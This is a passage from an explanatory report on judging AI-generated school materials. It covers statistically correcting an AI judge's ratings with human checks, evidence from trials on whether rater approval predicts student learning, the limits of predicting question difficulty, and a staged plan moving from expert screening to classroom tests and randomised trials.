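*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human-rated sample to estimate the judge's error, then subtracts that error from the judge's average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues.

Say the judge accepts 85% of the 2,000 quizzes, and people check a random 100:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
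|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 68 | 15 | 83 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

On these 100 quizzes, the judge accepted 83% and the people accepted 72%, so the judge's rate is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from the judge's 85% for all 2,000 quizzes gives a corrected rate of 74%. Starting from the people's 72% gives the same result. The judge accepted 83% of the sample but 85% of all the quizzes, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average, so the method adds 2 points to the people's rate.

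The standard error combines the uncertainty in the correction with the uncertainty in the judge's average:

√(0.178 ÷ 100 + 0.1275 ÷ 2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

The 0.178 is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts, a difference that is 0 on 81 quizzes, −1 on 15 and +1 on 4. The 0.1275 is the variance of the judge's verdicts (0.85 × 0.15). The 95% interval runs from about 66% to 82%. Without the correction, the judge's figure would have been 85% ± 1.6 points, which looks far more precise but is probably about 11 points too high.

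The 100 human ratings alone would have given 72% with a standard error of 4.5 points. Adding 2,000 verdicts from the judge therefore reduced the standard error by only 0.2 points, about as much as nine more human ratings would have.

A tuned version of the method does better by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less accurate. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, then n human ratings and N judged materials are worth about this many human ratings:

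n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N))

Here ρ is 0.49, so ρ² is 0.24, and adding the judge's scores to the 100 human ratings gives an estimate about as precise as one from 129 human ratings alone. Having the judge score 20,000 quizzes would raise the 129 only to 131. To get the precision of 200 human ratings from 100, the department would need a judge whose scores correlate with the human ratings at about 0.73.

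Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and using the human ratings alone if ρ² is below 0.2. These thresholds correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. Oak's judge had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.32 after the change, so it would probably add very little. Its ρ² may be better than this kappa suggests, though, because the judge's strictness also lowers kappa, and the correction removes that strictness.

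Unreliable raters make even a good judge less useful. If one teacher's scores have a reliability of 0.30, a judge that scored every quiz's true quality perfectly would still have a ρ² of only 0.30 with that teacher's scores. Averaging three teachers' scores raises the limit to 0.56. If a department's judge seems poorly aligned with its teachers, giving the teachers a clearer rubric may therefore help more than switching to a newer model.

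Arawjo advises having at least 30 human ratings for each source and tuning the judge on separate materials. Comparing two sources takes many more ratings. If the department splits its 100 checks evenly between two models, and the judge is wrong equally often on both, the plain correction gives a standard error of about 8.6 points for the difference. The models' acceptance rates would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to be significant.

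The correction also treats every human verdict as right. If five of the 72 quizzes that people accepted contain errors they missed, the corrected rate should be 69%, but the calculation still gives 74% with the same standard error. Reviewing only the 19 disagreements wouldn't find errors that both the people and the judge missed, so a subject specialist should also check a random selection of the quizzes that both accepted.

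## Whether raters' approval predicts learning

An AI judge that copied the science teachers' scores perfectly would still predict only what those teachers think of a quiz. The department also wants to know whether students will learn from it. For a highly rated quiz to improve a student's test results, four things have to happen:

| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail | What would show it |
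|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Students open the quiz | It sits unopened on the school's website | Usage logs |
| Intended use | They try each question before checking the answer | They paste the questions into a chatbot | Watching a class, answer times |
| Attention | They think about why an answer was wrong | They click past the explanation | Asking students to explain their answers |
| Effect | The practice improves what they can do later | The questions are too easy to teach them anything | An unaided test some weeks later |

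A panel that only reads the quizzes can't observe any of these links, but it can check some of the conditions for them, such as whether the answer key is right and the wording is clear enough for 12-year-olds. Teachers who try the quizzes in class can also see whether students use them properly and get some idea of whether they pay attention, but they would need a test to show that students learned something.

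When students drop off at several steps, the losses multiply. Suppose a quiz raises test scores by 0.40 standard deviations among students who do it properly. If 70% of the class open it, 70% of those try the questions honestly and 70% of those read the explanations, only 34% do it properly. The average gain for the class is then 0.14 standard deviations, assuming the other students gain nothing. The panel's score does not reflect this loss because it does not depend on how many students use the quiz.

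### What students did with approved materials

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers' ratings of AI feedback with students' reactions to it. The 1,899 students were taking a compulsory online university course in English as a foreign language and submitted 20,255 essay drafts. After each draft, they could open a screen that highlighted errors, explained them and suggested what to do. They had to make the corrections themselves.

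GPT-4o first corrected the sentences, and one of three systems then turned the corrections into comments. The "template" system filled in fixed phrases. In the "simple" system, GPT-4o wrote comments on the whole sentence, and in the "atomic" system, it wrote a comment for each edit. Each student's essays alternated between the three systems.

Four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, rated 581 of the 144,790 comments. In a sample balanced across the systems, they gave the simple system 4.5 out of 5 for overall quality, the atomic system 4.4 and the template system 3.1. Only 28% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with at least 98% for the other two. The teachers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, varied a lot between criteria:

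| Criterion | Alpha | Result, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|---|
| The correction is valid | 0.70 | 92% to 98% |
| The comment is factually correct | 0.65 | 92% to 96% |
| It explains what is wrong and why | 0.61 | 28% to 99% |
| Overall quality | 0.45 | 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 |
| It gives the correction directly | 0.40 | 84% to 100% |
| It is relevant to the error | 0.30 | 99% to 100% |
| Quality of the highlighting | 0.25 | 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 |
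| It includes something out of scope | 0.22 | 1% or less |
| It is comprehensible | 0.04 | 91% to 98% |
| It says what to do | −0.004 | 99% to 100% |

Some of the alpha values are low because nearly every comment met the criterion. But the teachers also seem to have had different ideas of what weaker learners can understand. Their alpha for comprehensibility was −0.18 for basic-level students and 0.39 for upper-intermediate students. When Coyne and colleagues discussed some of the disagreements with the teachers, each teacher stood by their own rating and could justify it.

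About half of the students (49.8%) never opened the feedback, and 13% of the comments appeared on a student's screen. Students clicked "like" or "dislike" on about 3% of the comments they saw, and 92% of those clicks were likes. Most of the 259 students who clicked did so only once.

Teachers' ratings averaged 4.12 for comments that students liked, 4.04 for those they viewed without reacting and 3.83 for those they disliked. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and none of the yes-or-no criteria was significantly related to likes either. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions "capture fundamentally different constructs". That is possible, but the study has too little data to show it. Students disliked only 45 comments in the whole course. Even if the teachers had rated all 45 alongside 250 others, and their ratings had a standard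 deviation of one point, a gap would have had to be at least about 0.45 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The three systems rank in the same order on students' average likes and teachers' average ratings. Students liked 90% of the template comments they reacted to, 93% of the atomic ones and 95% of the simple ones. With three systems and such small gaps, the matching order could easily be chance.

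Neither measure shows whether students learned, because the course did not test them before and after. Coyne and colleagues kept every draft, so someone could check whether students who opened a comment fixed the error and avoided it in their next essay. The most useful result for a school is probably that half the class ignored the feedback, which no rating of the comments could have revealed.

Aydemir and Kır found a similar mismatch in their mobile programming course. Ten experts approved about 85% of the AI's multiple-choice and true-false questions on average, but only 62% of its fill-in-the-blank exercises. Students completed the instructor's activities about once per view, and the AI's activities a little less than once every two views.

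This doesn't show that the experts were wrong. The instructor's activities came first, in weeks 9 to 11, and students' interest fell sharply after week 9. The experts also never rated the instructor's activities, so their 85% has no baseline. Completion is reported by week, not by question type, so readers can't tell whether students avoided the fill-in-the-blank exercises that the experts disliked. More students got full marks on all three AI activities than on all three of the instructor's, which could mean that they learned more or that the AI's questions were easier.

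### AI-assisted teaching in Turkish schools

A randomised trial can measure every step at once. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reported on one from a chain of private schools in Turkey. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, is the original paper on the trial.

The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 middle and high school students in 14 schools over ten weeks in spring 2025. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a commentary on the trial, the researchers randomised 85 subject departments, because teachers in the same department often share materials. Some departments carried on as usual. Others got a teaching assistant based on GPT-4o and linked to the national curriculum, with an hour of training, and a third group also got weekly reminders to use it. (In Edutopia's *With AI Lessons, Students Sense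 Your Absence*, the numbers are more than 500 teachers and 24 schools. If those are the numbers that started, most of the teachers are missing from the analysis, which would make the result less secure.)

Students whose teachers had the tool reported lower intrinsic motivation, by 0.11 standard deviations, and found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average results on external exams didn't change. But Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183 among students of teachers whose classes had been doing worse than others in the same department.

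The exam scores bunched near the top, so the exams may have missed some differences between students. The researchers didn't measure motivation at the start, so they relied on randomisation to make the groups comparable. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial tested access to this assistant rather than AI against no AI.

Nobody rated the lessons. The researchers neither observed classes nor analysed the materials, so the trial can't show whether a panel would have foreseen the drop in motivation. There is some reason to doubt it. Sungu suspects that AI material may be "technically good enough" but lacks the teacher's own style, and a blind panel reading a worksheet has no way of knowing what that teacher's style is. The logs suggest another explanation. Two-thirds of conversations with the tool were about producing materials, and the median conversation had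 only two prompts, so teachers may have done little to adapt what they got. (They may also have edited it elsewhere, which the logs wouldn't show.)

The English lesson-preparation trials had blind assessors, and the Turkish trial had exam results. A trial with both could test whether students learned more from the lessons that assessors preferred.

### Feeling of learning and test results

Students' reports of how much they learned may not match their test scores. The best-known evidence of this predates generative AI. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to a polished lecture or to a class in which they worked through problems themselves. The content was the same, and the groups swapped for a second topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active class but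 felt they had learned more from the lecture. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly.

Raters could make the same mistake with a smooth AI explanation that leaves students nothing to work out. This is an extrapolation, because the physics students were judging their own learning, not materials for someone else.

The largest recent trial also found that learning can improve without a detectable change in satisfaction. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-play simulations, for courses in applied science, technology and mathematics with 7,200 students. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term. Scores on supervised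 exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when averaged by class and 0.32 when averaged by student. The estimated change in course evaluations, averaged by class, was −0.10, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.10, so students may have been slightly more satisfied or noticeably less.

Yet when students in the same trial's AI classes were surveyed about the tools themselves, 16 said the tools had improved the course for every one who said they had made it worse. Only 41% of the students answered the survey, and those who disliked the tools may have been less likely to reply. Still, the survey alone would have suggested that the tools were a great success, even though the course evaluations suggested that they made no difference.

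Enjoyment and learning can also rise together. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI enjoyed the work more and scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later their lead was smaller. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. These two groups may have differed in other ways if students chose how to use the AI. But the contrast fits the second link in the chain, and a panel rating the chatbot's answers could not have observed it.

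It is hard to predict what will teach people even a simple skill. In *Coach not crutch*, by Lira, Rogers and colleagues, forecasters expected feedback from experienced human editors to improve people's writing more than practice with AI would, but in the experiments practice with AI improved it more. People who only saw an AI-written cover letter did as well as those who practised with the tool.

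### Predicting which questions are hard

A prediction about difficulty is easier to check, because the results are available as soon as a class takes the quiz. Difficulty also matters for learning, since students get little practice from questions they can all answer already.

Experts can sort some questions by difficulty. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), expert labels of easy, medium and hard matched US students' results on maths problems from a national assessment. At each grade level, students got the easy problems right more often than the hard ones. But these problems were professionally developed, not AI-written, and may be easier to judge than a chatbot's first draft.

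The evidence on AI-written questions is more limited and less encouraging. *AI in medical education* reports that experts rated ten AI-written questions as easy on average, but students' answers showed that most were moderately difficult. Ten questions on one test are too few to show how often experts underestimate difficulty.

An AI's own difficulty labels seem to be of very little use for predicting which questions students will get wrong. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, had two small models write questions for data science lectures and label each one easy, medium or hard. Across 311 questions and 7,888 answers, the labels correlated only 0.06 with how often students got the question wrong. The models had mostly given harder labels to longer questions and to those they classed as requiring more complex thinking.

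The students may have been too good for this to be a fair test. About 70% of the questions got only correct answers, so the data can't show which of those were harder. Each question had about 25 answers, and a question that 98% of students can answer has a 60% chance of getting 25 right answers out of 25 (0.98²⁵). But a teacher who relied on the "hard" label would still have been disappointed, because many of the questions labelled hard were evidently easy for these students.

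Students' answers can also reveal faults that raters may miss, such as poor *discrimination*, where students who do well on the rest of the test are no more likely than other students to get the question right. *From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) used both expert review and students' answers to evaluate reading questions for Portuguese primary schools. It found the AI's questions comparable in quality to human-written ones overall, with unclear and unanswerable questions in both sets. But the human-written questions discriminated better, and their wrong options engaged students more effectively.

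In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), questions that better separated stronger from weaker students tended to get slightly lower ratings (a correlation of −0.24), and questions that students answered correctly tended to get higher ones (0.48). A department that kept only its students' favourite questions could end up with an easy quiz that shows little about who has understood the topic.

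Careful editing doesn't guarantee the intended difficulty either. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, doctors in Singapore answered human-edited, AI-assisted questions and questions written by educators. They averaged 19.1 on the AI-assisted set and 21.1 on the other, a clear difference for these questions. But in a comparison of the questions rather than the doctors' totals, the share of correct answers was 7 percentage points lower for the AI-assisted questions, with an interval from 19 points lower to 6 points higher, so another set of questions might have shown no gap.

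The science department can test its own teachers with little effort by asking them to predict what percentage of students will answer each question correctly. With 20 questions, an observed correlation of 0.50 between predictions and results has an interval from 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to be very useful. With 200 questions, the interval narrows to 0.39 to 0.60. A term of weekly quizzes would easily supply 200 questions.

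### Trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with the largest gains among stronger students. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to those from Khan Academy without one. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

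The trials tested different tools, used in different ways by students of different ages, so their results don't contradict one another, and averaging them into a single "effect of AI tutoring" would make little sense. The Tennessee students seldom used the tutor, so that trial provides little evidence about how well it teaches when students use it. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, which makes it much harder for students to ignore the tool.

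A panel that read transcripts from all three tutors would judge only what the tutors wrote. Its ratings might help explain the results, but they could not show how many students would log in. Ratings can also depend on who gives them. For example, role-playing educators ranked Google's tutors in a different order than experts did.

### What ratings do better than trials

Trials can be too slow for schools. Three teachers can rate 20 quizzes in a day, while the university trial ran for three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, and its results came out in November 2026. The Turkish trial tested a tool based on GPT-4o, which was about two years old when the paper appeared in June 2026. Findings about how people use a tool may stay relevant longer than findings about the quality of its output, since a better model won't help students who never open the tool.

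Test scores also miss some serious faults. Suppose one of the model's quizzes gives a false cause for the seasons, and a 40-question exam has one question on it. Even if every student gets that question wrong, the class average falls by only 2.5 percentage points, and better quizzes on other topics could easily hide the drop. If a quiz suggests mixing bleach and vinegar at home, the exam probably won't show it. A chemistry teacher would reject that quiz on sight, and that decision shouldn't require a trial.

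Ratings are also more useful for fixing problems in the materials. A developer can learn what to change from a rater's comment that "the explanation gives away the next answer", but not from a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in exam results.

This is a strong case for having people check materials before students see them, but a weaker one for using small differences in ratings to decide which of two acceptable tools teaches better. If a panel of teachers rates one tool 4.5 and another 4.2, the difference could reflect clearer writing, a shorter text or the panel's taste. None of the studies described here shows how many points of approval correspond to a gain in learning.

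### From expert screening to a trial

The department can use each method for what it does best, and stop once the results are bad enough, or the decision minor enough, that further evaluation is unnecessary.

| Stage | What happens | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expert screening | Teachers and a subject specialist check a random sample of quizzes | Serious errors, unsafe content or a poor fit to the curriculum |
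| Small classroom test | A few classes use the quizzes for several weeks | Students don't use them properly, or test results are clearly worse |
| Randomised trial | Many classes or schools start at random times or with different materials | The interval includes a loss too large to accept |

Screening should lean on yes-or-no checks of accuracy and safety, and teachers can record their predictions of difficulty at the same time.

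For the classroom test, suppose four classes of 25 students cover eight topics. Two classes use the model's quizzes on the first four topics and the textbook's on the rest, and the other two classes do the reverse. Every student then has a test score for each source. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 across students, 100 students give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. In practice, the difference will have to be larger for the same chance of detection, because students in a class share a teacher and all are tested on the same eight topics.

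Someone who hasn't seen either set of quizzes should write the test, so that it doesn't favour one of them. Students should take it under supervision and without AI, as in the university trial. A second test a few weeks later would show whether any gain lasts. The department should also record how many students opened and finished each quiz, and ask a few to talk through their answers. If the results are poor, these records help to show why.

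Small trials can produce signs of learning quickly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes an exploratory trial in five UK secondary schools, in which Google's LearnLM model helped students on a maths platform they already used for regular lessons. The researchers saw signs of learning immediately, without having to write new tests or wait for the next exams. These signs don't establish lasting knowledge, but they are enough to decide whether a larger study is worth running.

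A full trial is too large for a single department to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs 392 students in each group. Students in the same class tend to have similar results, so randomising whole classes multiplies that number by 1 + (class size − 1) × the share of the variance that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and a share of 15%, the multiplier is 4.6, so each group needs about 1,800 students, or 72 classes. Adjusting for earlier test scores can reduce the number considerably. A vendor or a ministry could run such a trial, but a department can reasonably stop after the classroom test.

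When the vendor replaces the model, the department should repeat the screening and a short classroom test. A new trial is worthwhile mainly if the tool will be used differently, for example if students start using it without a teacher.

Schools that keep the panel's ratings alongside the test results can eventually check whether the ratings predict learning. Errors in both measures make the observed correlation weaker than the true one, which is multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the average of three teachers' ratings has a reliability of 0.60 and the measure of learning from each quiz has a reliability of 0.50. A true correlation of 0.60 will then appear as about 0.33, and detecting it takes around 70 quizzes, each with its own test results. Few departments will collect that many for one model, but several schools using the same rubric and tests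 could pool their data.
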